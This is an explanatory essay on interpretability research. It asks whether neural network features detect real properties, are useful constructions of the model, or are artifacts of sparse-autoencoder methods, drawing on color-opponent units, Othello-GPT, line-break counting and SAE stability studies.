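Usefulness alone doesn't make a feature a construction. A system can draw distinctions because they are useful and still match real differences in the world, as a bee's receptors do when they detect ultraviolet light. A feature is further from a simple detector if the network has recoded a real quantity along axes that suit its own computation, and further still if the feature represents something that doesn't exist outside the network, such as the word the network is about to output.

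### Opponent units in image networks

Human vision subtracts cone signals from one another, and some image networks learn to do something similar with the red, green and blue values of a pixel. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) describes small networks trained to classify low-resolution photographs of objects. Each network began with two "retina" layers, the second of which had between 1 and 32 channels. A layer with few channels is a *bottleneck*, because everything later layers receive must pass through it.

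The researchers measured each unit's response to the full circle of saturated hues and to a black image. They counted a unit as color-opponent if some hues raised its output above its response to black and others lowered it below that level. Nearly all the units in a one-channel bottleneck were opponent, but in all except the narrowest bottlenecks, up to half were not.

These networks learned from the same photographs and labels, so the photographs alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that a narrow layer has to encode color economically, and the red, green and blue values in photographs largely repeat one another. Harris and colleagues offer this only as speculation, but several of their control experiments fit it:

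| Change | Effect on color-opponent units |
|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | None appeared |
| Color channels shuffled at random in the training images | Most disappeared, though units opponent to spatial patterns remained |
| Training on house numbers, where color matters little | Far fewer, with only a slight rise in narrow bottlenecks |
| Images in a color format that already has opponent axes | Almost the same pattern as before |

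The shuffled images are the most informative control, because they contain the same values as the originals but no longer link a color consistently to a kind of object. The control with random weights may be weaker than it looks, because the networks' units replace negative outputs with zero. If all the units' biases started at zero, a black image would produce an output of zero everywhere, and no hue could lower a unit's output further.

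The effect was also much weaker in networks trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs. But these networks classified only 5% to 20% of the images correctly, so they may not have learned enough for the comparison to be fair.

The axes depend on the format of the input as well as on what the photographs show. The most common axis ran from green to magenta, which lines up with the extremes of the red, green and blue channels rather than with Hering's axes or the cone-opponent ones. When the researchers rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees, most units still responded most strongly to these extremes. A smaller group that had responded most strongly to orange-red shifted by exactly 90 degrees, to green. The first group's axes therefore seem to come mainly from the input channels, and the second group's from the colors of the things in the pictures.

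### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

The recoding was easy to see in the opponent units, but researchers at first missed it in Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and reported that the model maintains a representation of the board. Its training data contained 20 million games, according to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), and no mention of a board or any rules.

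Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty did poorly, so the original researchers concluded that the model encodes the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different categories: a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine"), one belonging to the opponent ("yours"), or an empty square. The table gives each probe's accuracy in its best layer:

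| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the choice of categories matters so much. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc belongs to the player to move when m = ct is +1. If the model encodes m along a direction, recovering the color requires

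c = mt

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. It can still identify the empty squares, which are the same in both codes.

The "mine" and "yours" code suits the task because Othello's rules are the same for both players. A model that uses it can learn the single rule that a legal move traps "yours" between two of "mine". If the model coded discs as black and white, it would need a rule for each player or an extra step to combine color with turn.

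*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurately one can predict an Othello board without working out any flips. Knowing only who placed a disc on each square, and how long ago, gives an accuracy of about 80%. The paper's linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so its score was no evidence that the model computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

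The model also uses the code to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it.

From about the middle of the game, though, correct predictions of legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than a fully correct board does, and the probes recover the board less accurately. By then, most of the remaining empty squares are more likely to be legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. If so, the model represents the board only as accurately as its task requires, as we would expect if features are useful constructions. But late boards may just be harder for the model to represent. It still uses its representation of the board late in the game, since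 interventions on that representation changed its predictions in the expected way.

A defender of the detector reading can accept nearly all of this. Whether a disc belongs to the player to move is a fact about the game, and the model's direction tracks it almost perfectly. The construction reading also explains why the model encodes that fact instead of the more obvious one, the disc's color. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity with a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. One researcher could correctly call the neuron a nonlinear code for distance, and another could correctly call it a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula.

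### Counting characters along a curve

Source code, emails and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a language model has to track how many characters are already on the line, but it receives tokens without their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this.

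In one of their examples, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because the line would have only 46 characters.

Researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would suggest a single direction along which the activation moves steadily as the line gets longer. Ten features from a learned dictionary divide the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

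The curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping vectors short. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the model would need some very long vectors, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. If the model encoded both as plain numbers, multiplying them would give 42 × 50 = 2,100 for this line. A line with a count of 30 and a width of 70 would give the same product, but it has 40 characters left instead of 8.

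Suppose instead that the model placed both numbers on a circle, with two degrees per character. An attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, could turn the count i forward by 16 degrees and compare it with the width k. The match between them would be

cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

This equals 1 whenever 8 characters remain, whatever the width, and falls to 0.44 when 40 remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in a similar way, although on the more complicated curve. The codes for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the turn, but line up almost perfectly at a small offset after it.

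With only one such head, the model would confuse some distances. In the circular example, the match is still 0.98 when 3 characters remain, and one of the real heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model therefore combines several heads with different offsets.

Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters on the current line by counting the tokens since the last line break, allowing about four characters per token, and correcting for long and short tokens. Layers near the end of the model represent the characters left on the line and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

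The researchers confirmed the curve's role by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Such codes may not be very general, however. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix-shaped count code at layer 5 had little effect at familiar line widths but caused more errors on wider lines. The helix also fit the activations much worse for counts above 150. Perhaps the model has another source for the count that is good enough for short lines.

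The content of the code is the number of characters, which anyone can check by counting. Its vehicle is a curve whose shape reflects what the model does with that number. The detector reading therefore seems right about what the code represents, and the construction reading explains how the code represents it.

The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. In files that record changes to source code, "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, some counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. The model had apparently misjudged the line's length, which is possible only if its internal code is supposed to track length.

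### Features for what the model is about to do

The line-breaking example also includes features that are harder to treat as detectors. Before the model writes "aluminum", a feature called "say aluminum" is active. It combines with a feature for the approaching end of the line to activate a break predictor, which makes a new line more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features, called break suppressors, activate when the next word only just fits.

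The break predictor responds to how far the next word would run past the limit. For "aluminum" and its space, that is 42 + 9 − 50 = 1 character. The training texts contain a real next word, so the feature can be right or wrong about whether it fits. When the model writes new text, the next word doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the overflow depends on a word that is only a plan inside the model.

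A "say aluminum" feature is more like a meal plan than a food diary. If both list soup for Tuesday and you eat pizza, the diary is wrong, but you just didn't follow the plan. Similarly, if the model writes "Al" instead of "aluminum", something else may have outweighed the feature, but the feature hasn't misdescribed anything.

The direction that makes a model refuse requests, which Barez and colleagues cite, may be similar. A researcher could easily label it "harmful request", because harmful requests usually activate it. But suppose a company retrains its model to answer questions about picking locks. The questions are as dangerous as before. If the direction stops activating on them, it tracked the model's refusal policy, not harm. The model might also have a separate feature for harm earlier in its computation, and the two would be easy to confuse in ordinary data.

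Someone who reads features as detectors could say that an output feature tracks the model's own next action. But then any direction that reliably affects the output would be an accurate detector of its own effects, which makes accuracy too easy, as does the claim that every direction detects whatever activates it. A better reply is that a refusal feature tracks what the developers wanted the model to refuse. This allows for errors, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer program. It also means that the developers' decisions set the standard of correctness, and a different company could have trained a different boundary without getting any fact about the requests wrong.

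### Does selection favor usefulness over truth?

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, give a general argument for expecting constructions. Natural selection rewards perceptions that lead to useful behavior, whether or not they are accurate. Male jewel beetles, for instance, recognize females by their glossy, dimpled brown wing cases. When people discarded beer bottles with a similar surface, the beetles swarmed them and ignored the females. Hoffman and colleagues compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon lets you delete a file that is neither blue nor rectangular.

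In one of their examples, a robot collects cans from squares that hold between 0 and 10 of them, and the payoffs for these quantities, in order, are 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the robot can see only two colors. If each quantity is equally likely, the average payoffs are:

| How the colors divide the quantities | Better color | Other color |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 cans and 6–10 cans | 4.83 | 3.80 |
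| 3–7 cans and all other quantities | 8.00 | 1.33 |

The first division preserves the order of the quantities, and the second ignores it but is much better for choosing squares. *#interfacetheory* (Lewandowsky, 2015) gives a similar example with berries. If red and green berries are nutritious and blue and yellow ones make you sick, the theory predicts that you would evolve to see only two colors, "gred" and "byellue".

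In simulations by Hoffman and colleagues, strategies that followed payoffs drove accurate ones to extinction unless the payoff consistently rose or consistently fell as the quantity increased. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* adds proofs that such payoff functions are very rare among all possible ones. For example, there are 39,916,800 ways to assign 11 different payoffs to 11 quantities, and the payoff consistently rises or falls in only two of them. The proofs treat every function as equally likely, and the paper argues that its critics have no good reason to prefer another assumption. But similar amounts of salt usually have similar effects on an animal, so payoffs in nature are not assigned at random. The count of possible functions is therefore a poor guide to how often payoffs consistently rise or fall in nature, though such payoffs may still be rare.

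Hoffman and colleagues conclude that even space, time and physical objects may be like icons on a computer desktop. The can example supports a much weaker claim, because the robot's better color still reliably indicates a fact about the square, that it holds between 3 and 7 cans. Byrne and Hilbert likewise treat an object's reflectance type as a fact about the object.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Most animals have more than one goal. A frog might need moderately salty water to lay eggs and fresh water to find food. If it sees very fresh and very salty pools as the same color, it can find a place to lay eggs but can't tell which pools have food. It could solve this by seeing the pools differently when it is hungry, but human perception, at least, doesn't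 seem to change with our goals. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them.

Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated agents that could see 11 quantities in only two colors. The agents always knew which payoff function currently applied and could change their choices to suit it, but they couldn't change which quantities had which color. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions and called a way of seeing accurate if it preserved the order of the quantities:

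| Payoff functions | Simulations in which accurate perception became most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

None of the payoff functions rose or fell steadily, so the result doesn't depend on the exception that Hoffman and colleagues had already allowed. The standard for accuracy is modest, since an agent meets it by only distinguishing 1–5 from 6–11. Accuracy also usually won only when the agents had a great many goals. Still, the simulations show that selection for usefulness alone can produce accurate perception.

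The order of the text partly determines which result is the better guide to a language model. In most such models, the activations for a passage can't depend on anything that comes later. If a question follows the passage, the model has to encode the passage before it has any information about the question, much like an agent with fixed perception and many goals. If the question comes first, the model can limit its encoding to what the question requires. The argument from Berke and colleagues therefore suggests that the same model could have more detector-like features for a passage when the question comes after it than when the question comes first, which researchers could test.

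### What would count against the construction reading

A researcher can usually think of some use for a feature after finding it, so the construction reading risks fitting any result. It becomes testable when its defenders state the use in advance. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they inferred from one line-boundary head that the model would need others, and then found them. Usefulness would have been a poor explanation of the color-opponent units that Harris and colleagues studied if the networks had developed just as many when color was useless for the task.

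If networks with different inputs, architectures and goals all learned the same axes, that would also be evidence against the view that features are useful constructions, because the simplest explanation would be that the axes come from the world. Bosch and colleagues point out that existing comparisons can't show this, because most of the networks learned from images that people took and categories that people named. They suggest including networks that learn from less familiar kinds of input, such as smells or echolocation.

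The most direct test for a single feature is to change what is useful without changing the external quantity the feature supposedly tracks. If white could trap discs in any direction in Othello but black couldn't trap them diagonally, the players would no longer follow the same rule, so a model would have a reason to encode whether a disc is black or white as well as whose it is. If a model trained on this game still had a linear code only for "mine" and "yours", that would be evidence against the usual explanation of the code.

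## The case that many features are neither

The detector and construction readings both assume that a proposed feature belongs to the model. That assumption needs checking when the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE produces a dictionary of directions for whatever activations it receives, and researchers choose in advance the dictionary's size and how strongly to limit the number of active features. If different choices produce different features from the same model, some of those features probably come from the choices rather than the model.

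### How the settings change what an SAE finds

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations. They pick some directions, make each activation by adding together a few of them chosen at random, and check whether an SAE can find the original directions.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2026). One used a TopK SAE, which keeps the K strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. The SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known directions when K was 20 and 23.4% when K was 50, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. A direction counted as recovered if some feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

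Allowing more active features can make an SAE worse at recovering true directions, because several wrong directions can add up to a right one. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0). If only one feature can be active, the SAE has to learn (1, 0) to reconstruct it. If two can be active, the SAE can use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which add up to exactly (1, 0) when each has a strength of 0.625. The reconstruction is perfect, but neither feature counts as a recovery because each has a cosine of only 0.8 with the true direction.

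*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found the same conflict between reconstruction and recovery in a small artificial model with 22 well-represented features:

| K | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

A researcher who could see only the reconstruction error would have chosen the worst dictionary. Recovery declined less steeply in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), from 100% at K = 32 to 93.9% at 64 and 86.7% at 128. But nobody knows the right K for a language model, and it presumably differs from one token to the next. The theory in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) guarantees full recovery when features are so rare that almost every input contains just one, but sentences probably don't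 meet that condition.

The type of SAE matters too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types on 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Every SAE was given the correct dictionary size and target number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active features differ between inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even by a looser standard of 0.8. It still explained about two-thirds of the variance in the activations.

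The researchers then made the frequencies unequal, as they are in real text, so that the most common directions appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the rest.

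Even a feature that the SAE finds can be inactive for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only if it ranks among the K strongest. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that widening dictionaries made rare features less likely to stay active when someone paraphrased the text, because those features often rank close to the cutoff. A small change in wording can push one below the cutoff even when the text is still about the same thing.

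### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, one feature often becomes several, which is called *splitting*. A small SAE might have a single coffee feature, while a larger one might have separate features for coffee as a drink, coffee shops and the price of coffee beans. The narrower features may all correspond to real distinctions in the model, but how many there are depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

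*Absorption* is harder to notice. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the example of a general feature for women's names and a specific one for the name Lily. Suppose the model represents women's names along a direction n and Lily along a perpendicular direction l, both of length 1. The activation for "Anna" contains n, and the activation for "Lily" contains n + l.

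An SAE with one feature for each direction must activate two features at strength 1 to rebuild "Lily", so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing along n + l can rebuild it at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a Lily feature that also encodes "woman's name", together with a general feature that activates on every woman's name except Lily.

A researcher who labeled the general feature "women's names" might conclude that the model fails to recognize Lily as a woman's name. In this example the model does recognize it, and the penalty alone causes the gap in the feature. Some of the coffee feature's misses, such as "ristretto", could have the same cause if another feature in that dictionary covers espresso terms.

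Sparsity can also favor features that combine properties. Grindrod describes a small SAE with five features: circle, square, red, blue and green. A blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have one feature for each of the six combinations of color and shape, so a blue square activates only one. With ten colors and ten shapes, separate features for each property would take 20 features, and combined features would take 100.

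Suppose the model computes color and shape separately. It could handle a green triangle even if the SAE's training text contained none, but the dictionary of combinations would have no feature for one. The combinations might still be useful, because if the model treats all blue squares alike, a researcher can test its behavior on them as a single case. But the dictionary would sort inputs, and the model would compute with far fewer things than the dictionary lists. A large enough SAE could even give every passage in its training data its own feature.

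Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no single dictionary size is right. They found that smaller SAEs lacked useful features that larger ones had, and that features in larger SAEs could often be broken down into features from smaller ones. Grindrod calls their argument somewhat preliminary because it relies on the behavior of just two SAEs.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and a *seed* determines which ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and changed only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

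On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. These shares depended on the type of SAE and on K:

| SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute values, about 62 active | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK, K = 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
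| TopK, K = 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK, K = 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share until it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. All the runs used the same text in the same order, so the figures leave out any differences that the choice of text would add.

The unstable features activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Their automatic descriptions were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones.

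Gerasimov and colleagues have a better explanation than noise for at least some of the unstable features. Suppose the activations for some group of inputs form a circle in a plane, as hues do. Three directions 120° apart can rebuild every point on the circle with at most two active at a time, and they work equally well if you turn all three by 60°. If one SAE learns the original directions and another learns the turned ones, each new direction is 60° from the nearest old one. That is a cosine of 0.5, so by the researchers' standard no feature has reappeared. But both sets of directions describe the same plane, just as Hering's axes and the cone-opponent axes describe the same space.

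The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The ordinary directions reappeared nearly every time. The features for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane.

In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE likewise spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. This is weaker evidence than the artificial case provides, because the subspace is so large. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random subspace as large as the unstable one would capture about 60% of the variance of unrelated directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

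### Random networks and random dictionaries

SAEs can find features that seem interpretable even in a model that has learned nothing, so such features don't necessarily show what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random weights. Across many model sizes and several ways of randomizing the weights, the features' label scores and the SAEs' reconstruction quality were often similar to those from trained models.

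A likely reason is that even a random network produces different activations for different tokens. An SAE can then find a feature that activates on "coffee", and the label "coffee" will predict its activity well. The feature tracks something in the text, but that pattern was already in the input, and the random network hasn't learned to use it for prediction.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same control on GPT-2 and found that the share of features reappearing with a new seed does separate the trained network from the random one. Features from the random network could still get high label scores, but few of them reappeared. In the trained network, a large share reappeared over a wide range of matching thresholds.

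Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping a trained model and randomizing parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and the SAE learned only when to use each one. In another, the weights that determine what triggers each feature stayed random. A milder version let the directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

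The paper's main comparison looks very bad for SAEs because the randomized versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In an editing test, the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

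The mild version is less random than it sounds, though. A direction that starts at a right angle to some real direction in the model can move far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while unrelated directions in a space this large usually have cosines near zero. The stricter versions are therefore more informative:

| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
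| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Training clearly improves reconstruction and editing but adds little to concept prediction, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and the test uses only the best match. About 30% of the features with random triggers also had label scores above 0.7.

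The random features are computed from a trained model's activations, so some of the information they capture is really in those activations. The experiment casts doubt on the inference from "this feature matches a concept" to "the model uses this feature as a unit". Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the current tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

### Are features the units of computation?

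Even a perfect SAE would describe a model completely only if the model computed entirely with the kind of features an SAE can find. This would be true under the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent everything along individual directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand on its own. A weaker claim, that networks represent many things along directions, has good support, including the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT. But a long list of successes doesn't establish the strong version, because researchers mostly write about the features they managed to interpret. If the strong version is false, listing a model's features and checking each one wouldn't be enough to show that the model is safe, since a dangerous computation could be missing from the list.

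Some steps in a computation have little meaning outside it. When you add 47 and 38 on paper, you carry a 1. You need it to get the right answer, but someone who adds 50 and 38 and then takes away 3 never uses it. If a network had a direction for something like the carried 1, the usual method of labeling, which is to look for what the activating texts have in common, would probably fail. Researchers might then mistake the direction for a failed detector, though it would be something the model constructed.

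A system can also behave as if it followed a rule without representing that rule anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, although it contains no rule for doing so. The tendency results from many other steps. A researcher could probably train a probe to predict early queen moves from the program's internal states, and then mistake the probe's direction for the cause.

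A feature's role may also vary with context. Suppose a feature activates most strongly on the names of sports teams. When the model chooses between "is" and "are" after "the Red Sox", it might use the feature only as a sign that the subject is plural. A single label based on the feature's strongest activations would miss this use.

Even if these arguments are right, networks could still have many real features. The arguments are only against assuming that all of a network's computation consists of such features. How much of it does is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between networks and tasks.

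### Meaning as a pattern of relations

*Holists* about meaning hold that a word's meaning comes from its relations to many other words. Grindrod argues that language models fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. Meaning then depends on which words are neighbors, and two models can agree on that even if their activation spaces have different axes or numbers of dimensions.

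Features seem to offer a rival account, in which meanings are built from parts. The meaning of "king" might combine features for masculine, royal and leader. An SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together, which can make this account seem necessarily true.

Grindrod replies with an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be duplicates, and you could use one strip to rebuild several words. What those words had in common would come from the printing and cutting and have no bearing on what they mean.

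Grindrod looks at interpretable features from real models. In an early SAE for a one-layer model, only four features contribute noticeably to "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". One responds to forms of "grow", one to "-ing" endings, one to words that predict "me" or "myself", and one to verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature reaches 45% of its maximum and the others 15% or less. It supplies most of the meaning, so the word has hardly been broken down. Features in larger models are often very specific, such as one for roofs and roofing materials and another for aviation regulations and pilot credentials. A dictionary with 34 million features has far more entries than English has words, so training it doesn't require finding a small set of basic meanings.

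Grindrod concludes that features are no more basic than words and belong in the same network of similarities. This view avoids the problem of choosing axes, because rotating the space doesn't change the distances and angles between activations.

But this argument is about meaning, and a feature can be a poor building block for meanings and still play a specific role in a computation. For instance, suppressing the "coff" feature made Llama avoid the word "coffin" without changing the subject. It would be hard to explain such a narrow effect using only the pattern as a whole.

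### Neurons that are cleaner than expected

Neurons are part of the model, whereas researchers add an SAE from outside. The neurons' axes also affect what the model computes. In a simple network, each neuron replaces a negative input with zero, so a pair of neurons with inputs (1, −1) outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45° gives (√2, 0), which the same rule leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The network would therefore compute something different if its neurons lay along other axes.

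The activations that pass from layer to layer are different, because one can usually rotate them without changing the model's output if one adjusts the surrounding weights to match. Gerasimov et al. and Korznikov et al. trained their SAEs on these activations, where the architecture favors any particular set of axes much less.

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Two studies from late 2026 found less mixing than most people expected. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if one considers their positive and negative activations separately. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

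Both results are weaker than "one neuron, one concept". Cammarata's count allows a neuron to have one job when positive and another when negative. Shone and Dunlap's finding allows a neuron to contribute different concepts at different times, as the "John" neuron does with a password cracker and a Gospel writer. A neuron can also have one clear job and still be only part of the unit that matters, if several neurons share the work or cancel one another's errors.

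Still, the findings are good evidence against the view that interpretable units come mainly from researchers' methods, since no researcher chose where the neurons would be. They don't support SAE features in particular, because if neurons are already fairly interpretable, there is less reason to replace them with a dictionary that depends on the seed and the value of K. Neuron labels also need the same checks as SAE feature labels. Neurons in a random network respond to some tokens more than others too, so a good label score could again reflect the text rather than anything the model learned.

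### Whose construction is it?

A feature that matches nothing in the world could be a construction by the model or one by the researcher. Researchers can often tell them apart by changing one of the two and keeping the other fixed:

| Change | Construction by the model | Construction by the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, K or dictionary size, same model | Should survive, though perhaps along different axes | Often changes or disappears |
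| Random weights in the model, same method | Should disappear | May survive |

Many cases will be mixed. In the circle example, the plane belongs to the model, but the three directions within it come from the SAE, so a researcher who named each direction would partly be describing the random seed used to train the SAE.

The seed is the easiest of these things to change, but changing it can't reveal an error that the method makes every time. The sparsity penalty favors the Lily exception whatever the seed, so "women's names except Lily" could reappear in run after run. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the SAEs with the highest share of stable features used an absolute-value penalty, the same kind that favors the exception in the Lily calculation. The experiments on unique hues had a similar problem, because only a second set of samples could reveal the effect of saturation. The equivalent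 for an SAE is to change the penalty or the dictionary size as well as the seed.

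## Does agreement between models show that they track the same world?

If a feature reappears when researchers retrain an SAE with a new seed, it probably belongs to the model. Agreement between separately trained models could also show that their features track the world, which is one thing the models have in common. But each of the three readings explains this agreement differently. On the detector reading, models agree because they track the same properties. On the construction reading, they agree to the extent that their inputs and tasks are alike. If the proposed features are neither detectors nor constructions, the agreement may come from the networks' common design or from how researchers measure it.

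### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, better models recover more of the reality that produces them.

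The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks favor simple solutions, which rules out many elaborate ones that a large model could otherwise learn.

These reasons explain why models might become alike, but not why the thing they share should be a model of the world. For that, Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about models that learn which observations tend to occur together. Under suitable conditions, the dot product of such a model's activations for observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

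log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

This is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, it is log(0.05/0.01) = log 5. It is zero for two unrelated things. Suppose every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and no two events share a photograph or a sentence. The photographs and the sentences then have the same probabilities as the events, so a vision model and a language model should arrive at the same dot products.

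Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. Human color vision is not one-to-one, since different light spectra (metamers) can look the same. Captions are not one-to-one either, since "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases, the information shared by two models' inputs will limit how far the models can agree.

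### How they measured agreement

Two models usually have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers compare the distances between inputs instead of the activations themselves. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the 10 images closest to it in a vision model and the 10 captions closest to its caption in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. They did this for every pair of layers and reported the result for the pair with the most matches.

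Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement score was 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 out of 10 neighbors. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks agreed more with one another.

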